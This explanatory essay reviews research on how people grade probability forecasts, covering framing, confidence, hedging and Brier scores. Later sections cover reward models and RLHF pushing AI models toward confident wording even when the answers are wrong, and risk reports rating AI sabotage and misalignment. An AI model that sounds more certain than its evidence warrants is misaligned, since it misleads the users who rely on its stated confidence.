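In the second experiment, Collins and Mandel also examined whether graders responded to the size of the forecast's error or to how well its implied advice had worked out. They measured error as the distance between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0). A 25% forecast of a rise has an error of 0.75 if the stock rises and 0.25 if it doesn't. For "unlikely" and "likely", they used the percentage each participant thought the word meant.

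Before learning the outcome, participants had also rated from 0 to 10 how clearly the forecast recommended buying the stock or leaving it alone. Collins and Mandel calculated an advice score by multiplying this rating by 1 if the forecast succeeded and by −1 if it failed, so the score was highest for clear advice that worked and lowest for clear advice that failed.

| Correlation | Forecasts in numbers | Forecasts in words |
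|---|---|---|
| Error with credibility | −0.40 | −0.26 |
| Error with credibility, controlling for the advice score | 0.04 | −0.03 |
| Advice score with credibility, controlling for error | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| Error with judged accuracy, controlling for the advice score | −0.06 | 0.03 |
| Advice score with judged accuracy, controlling for error | 0.17 | 0.68 |

Overall, participants rated forecasts with larger errors as less credible, as they should. But among forecasts with equal advice scores, error had almost no relationship with credibility. The same was true when participants rated accuracy, which error is supposed to measure.

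The numerical half of the experiment could not have shown that people ignore how far off a number is. Every numerical forecast was 25% or 75%, so the error was always 0.25 for a success and 0.75 for a failure. The advice score already reflected whether the forecast succeeded or failed, so after controlling for that score, error could explain almost nothing more. An experiment would need many different percentages to test whether graders distinguish a failed 60% forecast from a failed 95% one.

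The verbal half is more informative because participants interpreted the words differently, so errors varied among both the successes and the failures. Error still added nothing to the advice score. Even this result needs some caution because each participant translated the word only once, and such a rough measure of what someone understood will correlate weakly with everything.

The translations themselves were odd. Participants put "unlikely" at 48% on average and "likely" at 63%, although Collins and Mandel had expected about 25% and 75%. These averages count against the idea that "unlikely" lost more credibility because people took it to mean something extreme, such as 5%. For any forecast p, the Brier score when the event happens exceeds the score when it doesn't by

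(1 − p)² − p² = 1 − 2p

The difference is 0.5 when p is 25%, but only about 0.03 when p averages 48.3%. If participants had graded "unlikely" by their own translations, whether the stock rose or fell should hardly have affected their ratings on average. Instead, the outcome affected their ratings more than it affected the ratings of people who had read "25%".

Collins and Mandel were unsure why the average for "unlikely" was so high. The answers varied widely, with a standard deviation of 27 percentage points, and some participants may have given the chance that the stock would *not* rise. If many did, the translations are weaker evidence against the explanation that people interpreted "unlikely" as an extreme forecast.

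The published results are also inconsistent about whether "unlikely" gave clearer advice than "25%". In one sentence, the number gives the clearer recommendation (d = 0.64), but in the discussion, the word does. The discussion is almost certainly right. Participants found that "25%" conveyed the probability more clearly than it conveyed a recommendation, and that "unlikely" did the reverse. If "25%" had also conveyed a recommendation much more clearly than "unlikely" did, it would have been much clearer on both measures. Yet the only overall difference in clarity that Collins and Mandel report is between high and low probabilities. Teigen also reads the study as finding "unlikely" clearer.

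Four later experiments, with between 201 and 696 participants each, again used forecasts by an imaginary financial expert. People interpreted low probabilities more pessimistically when they were expressed in words than in equivalent numbers. The recommendations people inferred from the forecasts statistically helped explain why the format affected their decisions.

### Phrases with similar probabilities and opposite directions

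A phrase and a number differ in more than direction, so comparing phrases with each other is a cleaner test. Jenkins and Harris (2018), in *Maintaining credibility when communicating uncertainty*, used pilot studies to find two pairs of phrases. The low pair was "doubtful" (which people took to mean 25%) and "small chance" (30.5%). The high pair was "not entirely definite" (70%) and "good chance" (80%). An expert used one of these phrases, or a numerical range, to say how likely floodwater was to travel 7 km, and then the less probable outcome occurred.

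Participants considered the expert less correct when the phrase pointed away from the result. The effect appeared in both pairs but was larger in the high pair, where they rated the expert as less correct for saying "good chance" than for saying "not entirely definite" after the water stopped short. The expert's credibility also suffered significantly, but only in the high pair. Jenkins and Harris suggest that the effect was smaller in the low pair because "small chance" doesn't point clearly in either direction.

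Numerical accuracy may also explain the preference, because the phrases in each pair did not mean quite the same probability. When the flood reached 7 km, "small chance" had a Brier score of 0.48 and "doubtful" had 0.56 (lower is better). When it did not, "not entirely definite" scored 0.49 and "good chance" scored 0.64. Graders who cared only about numerical accuracy would therefore also have preferred the phrase that pointed the right way, and more strongly in the high-probability pair. The oil-price study doesn't have this problem, since most people there preferred the forecaster whose phrase suggested the *less* accurate probability.

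Jenkins and Harris (2020), in an article also called *Maintaining credibility when communicating uncertainty*, extended the finding to forecasts that succeed. Experts seemed less credible and less correct when their phrase pointed away from the result, even if they had considered that result more likely. For example, a forecaster who says that success is "not completely certain" can seem less credible when success follows, despite having expected it.

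The direction of probability words can also distort how judges grade a group of forecasters. In *Combining verbal forecasts*, Teigen, Juanchich and Løhre (2023) studied what people conclude when two advisers use similar phrases. Two positive phrases raised the combined estimate even when each conveyed a low probability, and two negative phrases lowered it whatever probabilities they conveyed. If two forecasters both say that a launch is "not certain" to succeed, and both mean 70%, a reader may remember them as jointly predicting failure.

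### Whether graders are wrong to respond to direction

According to the encyclopedia entry *Framing Effects*, the usual view is that different reactions to equivalent descriptions are evidence that people's decisions are incoherent. Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, argue that logical equivalence is not enough to justify that conclusion. The descriptions must also be what they call information equivalent, meaning that a listener can infer nothing relevant to the choice from which description the speaker used.

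Everyday descriptions often fail this test. People tend to call a glass "half empty" if it used to be full and "half full" if somebody has been filling it, so listeners can infer something about the glass's history from the phrase. Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe a similar explanation for the effect of labels on ground beef. The label "75% lean" may suggest that beef is usually less lean, and "25% fat" that it is usually less fatty.

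Probability phrases leak information in the same way. In a 2010 study that Teigen reviews, people typically described a probability that had risen from 30% to 60% as "probable", and one that had fallen from 90% to 60% as "not certain". A listener who hears "not certain" can reasonably guess that the speaker used to think the event more likely, or is correcting somebody who still does.

This offers a partial defense of Teigen's participants, who preferred forecaster A. Most people took "possible" to mean a lower probability than "not quite certain", so participants cannot have preferred A for implying a higher one. But "possible" may have suggested that A was arguing with people who had ruled out a price of $20, and "not quite certain" that B was arguing with people who took it for granted. When the price reached $20, A would have pushed opinion in the right direction and B in the wrong one.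 Rewarding A for that is sensible if the question is who improved on what others believed, but it is still a mistake if the question is whose probability was closer.

Yeung rejects the leakage defence for people evaluating a prediction. Yeung's argument is convincing for percentage forecasts, because a clue about the forecaster's attitude can't bring the stated probability closer to the result.

It is harder to call graders biased when a forecast uses only words, because they have to work out what probability "unlikely" meant, and clues about the speaker's attitude are legitimate evidence. It may also be fair to blame an adviser for a phrase that steered a client away from a profitable stock. Collins and Mandel's credibility score combined this kind of blame with accuracy and trust, so part of the effect of phrasing on that score may have been reasonable. But this doesn't justify the effect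 on the accuracy ratings, which tracked the implied advice almost as closely as the credibility score did.

### Reading a percentage as "at least"

A separate defence of people's responses is that they may read the numbers as minimums. In ordinary speech, "I have twenty dollars" is usually true of somebody who has twenty-five. Mandel found in 2014 that many people read "200 people will be saved" in the disease problem as at least 200. For them, the two descriptions of the programme were not equivalent, so they had a good reason to respond to them differently.

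This reading would fully justify the congruency effect for forecasts. Suppose B beats A. "At least a 30% chance that B wins" allows any probability for B from 30% to 100%, so its Brier score could be from 0 to 0.49. "At least a 70% chance that A wins" allows B at most a 30% chance, so its score must be from 0.49 to 1. A grader who reads both forecasts as minimums should rate the first as more accurate.

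In Yeung's Experiment 6, nothing in the subjects' explanations suggested that they read the numbers as minimums. After seeing both wordings, most subjects agreed that the two were logically the same, which would not be true if both numbers were minimums. Even those who agreed still rated the congruent wording higher. These two results are stronger evidence against the reading than the explanations are.

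The "at least" reading could still explain part of the effect. Subjects gave their first ratings before seeing the second wording. Some may have first read the percentage as a minimum, then as an exact number once they read that a 20% chance for one party meant an 80% chance for the other. The gap between the wordings did shrink at that point. Writing "exactly 30%" in the original forecast would test this more directly.

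### Forecasts written by AI

The forecasters in these experiments were economists, geologists, volcanologists and financial advisers, and none of the studies told participants that an AI had made the forecast. People may be slower to infer advice when a chatbot says "unlikely" than when an adviser they are paying says it. But direction is a property of ordinary language, and the sentence-completion test doesn't depend on who wrote the phrase.

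The leakage defence, by contrast, depends on who chose the words. When a tournament's organisers write the question and the model supplies only a percentage, the choice between "pass" and "fail" gives no information about the model's beliefs. The two wordings are then logically equivalent and also carry the same information, so a grader who responds to the difference is making a mistake.

A chatbot that answers in prose chooses its own phrases, and its choices might be informative. One could check by also asking the model for a percentage and comparing events that it gave the same number. Readers would have reason to consider the phrase as well as the percentage if events the model called "possible" happened more often than those it called "not certain", but not if both kinds happened equally often.

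## How stated confidence changes human grades

People judge a forecast before its outcome is known, and the size of the stated probability affects their judgment. The marketing researchers Rajesh Bagchi and Elise Chandon Ince ran eight studies in which participants read that an event had either a 70% or a 30% chance of happening. According to *Predicting the weather or the economy?* (2015), a press release about the work, the events included a team winning a basketball game, a stock price rising and a book getting published. Participants thought the forecaster who said 70% was more confident and trustworthy, had done more research and had made a more accurate prediction.

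None of this follows from the numbers. A 30% chance that A wins is a 70% chance that A loses, so both forecasters lean equally far towards one result. If a forecaster's probability p is correct, her expected Brier score is

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

which is 0.21 for 70% and for 30%.

*Observers expect forecasters to show high confidence*, a blog post that reprints the studies' abstract, includes the researchers' explanation that people judge a forecast by how well it predicts the event it names. On this account, people take "a 30% chance that A wins" as a weak prediction of a win and overlook that it is also a fairly strong prediction of a loss.

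Some people notice the complement if they slow down. In another test of the choice between a model that is right 50% of the time and the more useful one that is right 30% of the time, Naborn (2022) used a baseball game and 749 people. After they had chosen, Naborn asked them to pause, think hard and choose again, and their second choices were much less biased. (One line of the poster describes nearly all the switches as going the other way, which is presumably a slip.)

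### Separating confidence from polarity

Yeung's congruency effect appears when people grade different wordings of the same forecast after the result is known. Bagchi and Ince compared forecasts that disagreed, and people preferred the higher number even without a result. Neglect of the complement may contribute to both effects, but the preference for high numbers cannot explain Yeung's football experiments, where the congruent forecast had the lower number (30% against 70%) and still got better ratings. Yeung also found no sign that perceived overconfidence explained the congruency effect.

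Several changes to a forecast are easy to confuse here:

| Change | Example | Same content? | Distance from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polarity | "70% A wins" becomes "30% A loses" | Yes | Stays at 20 points |
| Level | "70% A wins" becomes "30% A wins" | No | Stays at 20 points |
| Confidence | "70% A wins" becomes "95% A wins" | No | Rises from 20 to 45 points |
| Hedging | "A will win" becomes "Perhaps A will win" | No | Falls by an unstated amount |

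Rewording a forecast from "A has a 70% chance of winning" to "A has a 30% chance of not winning" changes its polarity. A different grade is always a framing effect only for this kind of change, because no other kind leaves the forecast logically the same. Changing the stated confidence changes the forecast itself, so a grader who prefers 95% to 70% may have a good reason, such as knowing that A won.

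Judges can mistake a change in polarity for a change in confidence. If Bagchi and Ince are right, a forecaster who restates "a 30% chance that A wins" as "a 70% chance that A loses" will seem more confident and better informed, although both statements give A the same chance of winning.

### Picking the winner or getting close

Once a result is known, many people judge a forecaster mainly by whether they picked the right side. Jay Naborn and Jonathan Bogard studied this in fifteen experiments published in the *Journal of Marketing Research*. In one, 164 people recruited online read that pundit A had predicted Smith would win an election by 9 points, while pundit B had predicted Jones would win by 1. Smith won by 3. Participants preferred pundit A (d = 0.58, a medium-sized effect), even though A's prediction was off by 6 points and B's by 4.

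Naborn and Bogard propose that people grade a prediction's winner and margin separately, then give more weight to whichever matters more in the situation. They tested this with 443 people, using a game between the Wildcats and the Bulldogs. One fan predicted that the Wildcats would lead by 10, and the other predicted that the Bulldogs would lead by 3. The Wildcats led by 2. For some participants these were full-time scores, and for others they were half-time scores, when leading matters less. The preference for the fan who picked the right team was weaker in the half-time version.

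This result also supports the objection that people may simply care who wins. Someone who wants to know who will govern has little use for a good estimate of the margin. Pundit A can even get a better Brier score than pundit B, despite the worse estimate of the margin. Suppose that both pundits' errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of five points. Pundit A's forecast then implies about a 96% chance that Smith wins and pundit B's about a 42% chance, for Brier scores of 0.001 and 0.34 (lower is better).

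Naborn and Bogard reply that the most important part of a result may not be the best evidence of a forecaster's skill. In a tournament they simulated from professional forecasts of American football games, forecasters who had picked the winner were about 4% less likely to pick the next winner than forecasters who had come closer on the margin. This is the right kind of evidence because it tests which record better predicts future performance, but the difference is small and comes from one sport.

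Another of their experiments is less convincing. Participants read that there had been a 60% chance of rain in an area full of one candidate's supporters, many of whom would have stayed home if it had rained. It stayed dry, and she won by 2 points. Participants still preferred the pundit who had predicted a 9-point win over the one who had predicted a 1-point loss. Naborn and Bogard interpret this as rewarding luck. But if participants did not know whether the pundits had already allowed for the weather, they could not tell how much of the success was luck.

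Grading probability forecasts by which side of 50% they fall on is misleading mainly around 50%. If A wins, a forecaster who gave A a 51% chance has a Brier score of 0.240, and one who gave A 49% has a score of 0.260. The forecasts are nearly the same, but a judge grading this way would call the first right and the second wrong. The judge would also treat a 95% forecast for A as no more right than the 51% forecast.

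### The appeal of being exactly right

Dietvorst (2025), in *Understanding People's Preferences for Predictions*, found a similar preference in forecasts of quantities, such as tomorrow's high temperature. The sixteen studies tested whether people have diminishing sensitivity to error, meaning that each extra unit of error bothers them less than the one before. One way to write such a penalty is

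penalty = eᵅ, with α between 0 and 1

where e is the size of the error. Squared error, which many statistical models minimise, has α = 2, so each extra unit costs more than the last.

In one study, people imagined predicting how many of a flower's five petals would have spots and rated how happy they would be with errors of different sizes. On a nine-point scale, their ratings fell by 2.30 points between a perfect prediction and an error of one petal. Each additional petal of error lowered the ratings by no more than 0.95 points.

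People kept this preference when it cost them money. In Study 3b, 502 participants saw nine past predictions from each of two models, then chose one model to make a prediction that would determine their bonus. One model was exactly right six times and missed the other three by 3, 7 and 11. The other was never exactly right but had smaller errors on its worst predictions. The bonus started at $1.21 and fell by one cent for each unit of squared error, so it would average about $1.07 with the model that was never exactly right and $1.01 with the other. Even so, 87% chose the model with six perfect predictions.

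There is a limit to this, because most people care about the size of errors to some extent. In Study 3c, people could choose a model that was perfect two times in ten but otherwise missed by 4 or 8, or a model that was always off by 1. Both choices paid the same on average, and 92% of people chose the model that was always off by 1.

Confusion about numbers does not seem to be the cause. In Study 1c, people predicted the next value from a set of past results. Of those who answered all three numeracy questions correctly, 70% chose a value at or near one of the most common results, compared with a third of the 15 people who answered none correctly. In Yeung's experiment on choosing between analysts, however, the more numerate subjects did better by the Brier score.

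The same preference would favor exaggerated forecasts if people applied it to probabilities, which Dietvorst's participants did not grade. Only a forecast of 0% or 100% can exactly match the outcome of a yes-or-no event. Alice and Bob, the forecasters in the earlier Brier score example, gave 60% and 100% to an event with a true probability of 60%. If a grader's penalty is the square root of the distance between the forecast and the outcome, Alice's expected penalty is 0.6 × √0.4 + 0.4 × √0.6, or about 0.69, and Bob's is 0.40. Bob therefore does better under this penalty, although the Brier score ranks Alice first. Any penalty with α of 1 or less gives forecasters a reason to exaggerate.

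### When confidence looks like incompetence

Evidence on advice suggests that people do not dislike uncertain forecasts in general. In *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (2018), Celia Gaertig and Joseph Simmons reported 11 studies with 4,806 participants, who made a forecast after getting advice and then rated the advice or chose between advisers. Participants marked down advisers who said they were "not sure", but not those who gave a numerical probability or a range, or who said that one event was "more likely" than another.

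"I'm not sure" suggests that the adviser may know too little, whereas "a 70% chance" can be an expert's precise description of an uncertain event. According to Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence*, the one exception was that participants disliked it when advisers who otherwise seemed confident added "probably". In later work by Gaertig and Simmons (2023), adding a confidence interval to a numerical estimate made people more likely to follow it in all but one of the studies, although some of the increases were not significant.

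People also differ in how they interpret confidence. In *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* (Palmeira and Heath, 2025), participants took the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles with tempting wrong answers. Those who did badly saw high confidence as a sign of expertise. More reflective participants tended to see it as a sign of incompetence, and rated moderately confident advisers as more expert, unless an expert could reasonably be certain in that situation. The pattern appeared in financial advice, product performance and sport.

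Palmeira and Heath also found that advisers seemed more expert when their confidence varied between predictions, even if their average confidence was lower. This is often a sensible way to judge expertise. Suppose one forecaster says 70% every time and is right 70% of the time. Another says 90% for half of the events and 50% for the other half, and is also well calibrated. The first has an average Brier score of 0.21, while the second has 0.17 (lower is better) because she can tell the easy cases from the hard ones. But a forecaster could also vary her numbers at random to look expert, and a grader would need to know the outcomes to detect this.

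### How annotators treated hedged answers

The same question arises when people rate chatbot answers, which are usually factual rather than forecasts and often express doubt in words. The best-known evidence is somewhat dated. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) studied epistemic markers in models available in 2023. These markers are phrases that express certainty, such as "I'm certain it's", which the paper calls strengtheners, or doubt, such as "perhaps it's", which it calls weakeners.

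Preferring an answer without a weakener is not a framing effect, because "perhaps it's Nouakchott" claims less than "it's Nouakchott". Whether the weakener improves the answer depends on whether the answer is right. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, set out the order that a knowledgeable grader should follow, from best to worst:

1. A correct answer stated directly
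2. A correct answer with a hedge
3. A wrong answer with a hedge
4. A wrong answer stated directly

The Brier score produces the same ranking if we treat the hedge as a lower probability that the answer is correct. A grader is biased against uncertainty if she prefers the direct answer even when it is wrong.

Zhou and colleagues looked for this bias in four public datasets used to train models on preferences. Each entry contains two texts, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. They counted how often each kind of marker appeared:

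| Marker | Share of chosen texts | Share of rejected texts |
|---|---|---|
| Weakeners | 4.47% | 5.02% |
| Strengtheners | 2.72% | 2.95% |

Both kinds were significantly more common in rejected texts. When Zhou and colleagues compared texts in pairs, annotators preferred texts with weakeners 9% less often than plain texts and 8% less often than texts with strengtheners. They also preferred plain texts to texts with strengtheners, so they disliked doubt but did not favor emphatic certainty.

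These differences are small, and the texts also differed in many other ways. Writers and models hedge more on questions they are likely to get wrong, so the counts could reflect a bias against uncertainty, annotators who were good at spotting wrong answers, or both. One of the datasets is also synthetic, so its choices may be weak evidence of human taste.

Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people hard questions about capital cities and only the beginning of an AI's answer, such as "I think it's". Participants relied on the AI about 90% of the time when the wording expressed confidence or was a plain statement, and looked up the answer about 90% of the time when it expressed doubt. A model that leaves out its doubts therefore comes across as certain even if it doesn't claim to be.

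### From a rating to a model's phrasing

A slight preference among raters can have a large effect on how a model writes. The common training method in which a second model learns to predict raters' choices is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and the second model is called the reward model. In the usual formula, the probability that a rater prefers reply a to reply b is

1 / (1 + e^(r(b) − r(a)))

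where r is the reward model's score for a reply. If raters choose direct replies over equally good hedged ones 55% of the time, the reward model fits their choices best by scoring direct replies higher by ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2.

Small biases in ratings matter because training the LLM to earn high scores can magnify them. During this training, developers add a penalty for moving too far from the LLM's original behaviour. In the ideal case, training multiplies the odds of a direct reply by e^(gap/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. With a gap of 0.2 and a β of 0.1, the odds rise by a factor of about 7.4. A model that used to hedge half of its replies would then hedge about 12% of them, although its raters were almost indifferent. Real training does not match this ideal exactly.

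Zhou and colleagues found traces of the bias both in a reward model's scores and in the phrasing of trained models. They had a reward model trained on the four datasets score the opening phrases of answers without the answers themselves. Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, strengtheners 0.82 and weakeners −1.86. Poor accuracy could not explain the low score for weakeners, because there were no answers to be wrong. They also found that models used more weakeners than strengtheners before RLHF, and more strengtheners than weakeners after it.

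Training text, as well as RLHF, can influence how much a model hedges. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), a review of how models express doubt, reports that epistemic markers are more common in some subjects than others in the text models learn from. A model may therefore hedge more on those subjects regardless of how likely it is to be right. For forecasts with known outcomes, developers can avoid the influence of raters' preferences by training on a proper scoring rule instead of human ratings.

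### Whether the bias persists

Newer reward models still score hedged answers lower. Fein and colleagues tested five models, including the one Zhou and colleagues had used and several near the top of a standard leaderboard. They added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" before some of the answers to questions on mathematics and general knowledge. All five models scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it was hedged. When only the correct answer was hedged, their accuracy at picking it over a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6%.

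This is better evidence than the counts in the preference datasets, because only the hedge in the answer changes. It also shows the bias where it does the most harm. A reward model that scored direct answers higher only when they were right would train a model to be confident when it is right.

Fein and colleagues reduced the bias without retraining. They recorded a reward model's internal activations, the lists of numbers it computes while reading, for hedged and direct versions of the same answers. The difference between the two averages gives a direction that represents hedging. They then removed the part of each activation that lay along this direction:

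h′ = h − (p · h)p

where h is the original activation and p is the direction, scaled to length 1. After this change, every reward model preferred direct answers on questions where it had ranked the plain answers correctly, and hedged answers where it had ranked them wrongly. That is close to the ideal order, though the experiment did not involve forecasts.

A biased reward model does not prove that today's raters are biased, since developers may train it on old ratings or on ratings from other models. Recent experiments with people have had more mixed results. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), 210 people rated how confident an AI's messages seemed and how likely they were to be correct, from 0 to 100, in a study with five versions of the messages or setting. Hedged messages seemed much less confident than messages with a description (58.5 against 85.7) and less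 likely to be correct (56.1 against 67.3). But in a version with a visible board, messages seemed nearly as confident as those with a description (83.3) and still got the lowest rating for correctness (53.7), so confidence alone did not persuade people that the AI was right.

Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, studied the extreme case, in which an AI declines to answer. They showed 599 people a series of 18 responses that included correct answers, false answers and, for most participants, refusals. People were most satisfied with correct answers and least satisfied with refusals. False answers came in between, even though participants recognised that they were less accurate than the correct ones.

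This suggests that the question raters are asked matters a good deal. Developers who ask raters which reply they prefer may reward a false answer over an honest refusal, even when the same raters would have marked the false answer low for accuracy. Nahar and colleagues also found that refusing some questions did not make an AI's other answers seem more accurate, whereas Palmeira and Heath's human advisers gained credibility by varying their confidence. The comparison is loose, because a 55% forecast still helps the user a little, while a refusal gives them nothing to work with.

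Expressing uncertainty can also raise people's opinion of an AI. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) describes an experiment in which users trusted an AI more, were more satisfied with it, and did better at their task when it expressed a suitable amount of uncertainty than when it sounded too confident or not confident enough. Raters in a typical training exercise judge a reply immediately, so they have less chance to discover that a hedge was justified.

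### How people react when an AI is wrong

Dietvorst notes that earlier research found people sometimes abandon algorithms after seeing them make mistakes, even when the algorithms would earn them more money. Study 3d shows how the pattern of mistakes affects this. In it, 501 participants predicted a machine's output from three input numbers. After 20 practice rounds with feedback, they chose whether to rely on their own prediction or a statistical model's for a bonus of $1, minus 10 cents per unit of error.

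The model was always off by 1 for one group, while for the other it was exactly right half the time and off by 2 the other half. Both versions had the same average error and average payout, yet 36% of the first group used the model, compared with 51% of the second. Participants' own predictions were off by 1.77 on average in practice, and only 11 people did better than the model, so most of those who rejected it were giving up money.

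A good probability forecaster resembles the model that was always off by 1, because a forecast of 70% is never exactly right, whatever happens. People might therefore prefer an AI that makes bold predictions and is sometimes badly wrong over a well-calibrated one. Gaertig and Simmons found that people don't mind numerical probabilities, which is some reason to doubt this, but their participants were judging human advisers.

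Confident errors can also make people worse at deciding when to trust an AI, even after its stated confidence becomes reliable. In another of Zhou and colleagues' experiments, people played 50 rounds of a trivia game and decided each time whether to trust an AI's answer. During the first 20 rounds, the AI gave one group five wrong answers with strengtheners and another group five correct answers with weakeners. After that, its markers were reliable for both groups. In these later rounds, the first group made the right decision 86% of the time, compared with 98% for the second.

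None of these experiments had people grade the same mistake by a human and by an AI, so they cannot show that graders hold AI to a harsher standard. They do show that people react to more than the size of an error. For example, in Müller (2025), *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation*, participants watched sequences of images from near railway tracks, in which a simulated AI had highlighted the people it detected, and rated how well it had done its job. An instruction video had told them that the AI's only task was to detect people and that it could not judge danger. Even so, the position of people relative to the tracks had the strongest influence on the ratings.

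Graders may judge a forecast more harshly when the outcome does more harm. Suppose one forecaster gave a 10% chance to a flood that killed hundreds, and another gave a 10% chance to a football upset that also happened. Both have a Brier score of 0.81, but graders are likely to judge the first much more harshly. That may be fair if the forecaster was responsible for warning people about the flood, but the deaths do not make the 10% forecast any less accurate.

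## Risk estimates that no outcome has tested

Suppose an AI developer estimates a 2% chance that its new model will contribute to a serious harm within a year, and a critic estimates 10%. The year passes without one. The developer's Brier score is 0.0004 and the critic's is 0.01, so both look excellent. But the outcome is weak evidence about who was right, because a year without serious harm was nearly as probable on the critic's estimate (90%) as on the developer's (98%). A neutral observer should shift the odds towards the developer by a factor of only 0.98/0.90, or about 1.09. Ruling out a yearly risk of 2% at the usual 95% standard would take 149 such years in a row.

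For harms this rare, graders have to judge the estimate by its wording, its reasoning and how bad the harm sounds. People tend to focus on severity and neglect probability. In research that Teigen describes, people explaining why activities such as mountain climbing are risky always mentioned how bad the result could be, but fewer than 15% of explanations mentioned how probable or frequent it was. People usually said something like "you can fall and be killed", which is true at any probability above zero.

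### The same 2% in several wordings

The developer could state its estimate in at least three ways:

- There is a 2% chance of serious harm in the next year.
- There is a 98% chance of no serious harm in the next year.
- Out of every 100 models like this one, 2 will contribute to serious harm in their first year.

The first two are equivalent, but the third adds a claim about a group of similar cases. Such a claim is natural for surgery, where hospitals have records of many similar patients, but nobody has observed 100 models like the newest one.

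The first two wordings also make the same change in risk look larger or smaller. If a new safeguard halves the risk, "2% chance of serious harm" becomes 1%, while "98% chance of no serious harm" becomes 99%. Readers who respond to ratios will see a large improvement in the first case and hardly any in the second.

In Teigen's example, a 20% chance of a new pandemic within ten years sounds alarming, while the equivalent 80% chance of no pandemic sounds more reassuring. A developer who reports a "98% chance of no serious harm" may also seem better informed than one who reports a 2% chance of serious harm, since Bagchi and Ince found that people put more trust in forecasters who give higher numbers. If the year passes without serious harm, the 98% wording also matches the outcome, so judges may grade it higher in hindsight too.

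All three wordings need a time period. A constant risk of 2% a year becomes about 18% over a decade (1 − 0.98¹⁰). A reader who misses the words "in the next year" could therefore misjudge the risk by far more than the choice between "harm" and "no harm" should change their estimate.

### Medical and legal decisions

In the classic study of reworded risks, *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies*, McNeil, Pauker, Sox and colleagues (1982) asked people to imagine having lung cancer and to choose between surgery and radiation. The participants were 238 patients with other chronic conditions, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians. Some read the chances of living and others read the chances of dying.

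All three groups found surgery much more attractive when the odds were given as chances of survival. Among physicians who knew which treatment was which, 84% chose surgery after reading that 90% of patients survive the first month, but only 50% did after reading that 10% die in it. Radiation carries almost no immediate risk of death, so physicians given survival rates compared 90% with about 100%, while those given death rates compared 10% with about zero. The difference is about ten points in both cases, but surgery looks much worse in the second comparison.

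Medical training clearly did not make people immune to framing. But these physicians were choosing a treatment for themselves in a hypothetical case, not rating the quality of an estimate, and few researchers have repeated the full design.

Printing both probabilities may not be neutral either. In a later experiment on drug treatments, 208 visitors to a cancer institute and 216 nursing students read about the chances of surviving, the chances of dying or both. The framing effect seemed to come mainly from whether the description included the word "survive", which also appears when both probabilities are given.

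The legal evidence is closer to AI risk because it involves decisions about whether to restrain someone who might cause harm. In *The Effect of Framing Actuarial Risk Probabilities on Involuntary Civil Commitment Decisions*, Scurich and John (2011) studied decisions to hold a psychiatric patient against their will, using actuarial risk estimates, which are based on statistics about similar people. Participants generally authorised commitment when they read of a 26% probability of violence, but favoured release when they read of a 74% probability of no violence. The effect was strongest at moderate levels of risk, where the decision was presumably least clear.

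Frequencies can alarm people more than percentages do. Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor told one group of clinicians that 20 out of every 100 patients like Mr. Jones would commit a violent act, and told another group that such patients had a 20% chance of doing so. In the first group, 41% refused to discharge him, compared with 21% in the second. A likely reason is that "20 out of every 100" leads readers to picture the 20 violent patients.

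One remedy is to give readers a number to compare the estimate with. *The Intricate Nature of Evaluability* (2026) reports two experiments in which people evaluated positively or negatively worded scenarios, and only some of them saw a base rate (how common the thing usually is). Those who saw one responded more to the size of the number, but the wording biased their evaluations just as much as it did for the others. A developer that prints last year's 1% beside this year's 2% may therefore help readers see that the risk has doubled, but they may still judge "2% harm" differently from "98% no harm".

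None of these experiments involved a risk from AI, but they make it likely that wording affects how people respond to such risks. The treatments, patients and numbers varied a good deal, but equivalent descriptions still led to different decisions.

### "Unlikely" and "a low probability" in climate reports

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose reports summarise climate research for governments, assigns a range to each of its probability phrases. "Unlikely" means 0–33% and "very unlikely" means 0–10%. The ranges define the phrases, but "unlikely" still draws readers' attention to the chance that the event won't happen.

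In *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*, Juanchich, Teigen, Shepherd and Sirota tested how wording affects people's responses to low-probability events. According to Teigen's summary, people tend to disregard such an event when it is described as "unlikely". The researchers recommend saying it has "a low probability" instead, which keeps attention on the possibility that it will happen.

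Whether the change makes readers more accurate depends on how they would otherwise have responded. It would help someone who treats a 10% chance of disastrous flooding as zero, but might not help someone who already overestimates the danger.

A fixed scale also works poorly for harms that vary in size. In one of Teigen's studies, participants saw a probability distribution for the cost of a highway. The range from $100 million to $110 million had a 16% chance, and 79% of participants called a cost in that range "likely". Few called the highest or lowest costs "likely", although each of those ranges also had a 16% chance. People seem to use "likely" for typical amounts, whatever their probability. A phrase such as "the likely damage from an attack" may therefore describe the middle of a wide range and leave out a much worse result that is not especially improbable.

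### "Low" and "very low" in AI risk reports

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, publishes regular assessments of catastrophic risk. The February edition of its *Risk Report* (2026) covers four kinds of risk. It rates the risk from automated research as "very low", and the risks from sabotage by AI models and from known types of chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". For new types, the rating is "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty".

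Anthropic has since changed its rating for misalignment, the risk that a model acts on harmful goals of its own. In April, its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) rated the risk from Claude Mythos Preview as still very low, but higher than before. Anthropic changed the label in August, and Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026) reported the change alongside the company's plan not to release a stronger internal model, Model 2. Anthropic kept the new label for Claude Mythos 5.2 in November, and the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz tentatively agreed with it in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), his review of the model's safety documentation.

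| 2026 | Main models | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| February | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for earlier models |
| June | Claude Mythos 5 | Very low |
| August | Claude Mythos 5 and Model 2 | Low |
| November | Claude Mythos 5.2 | Low |

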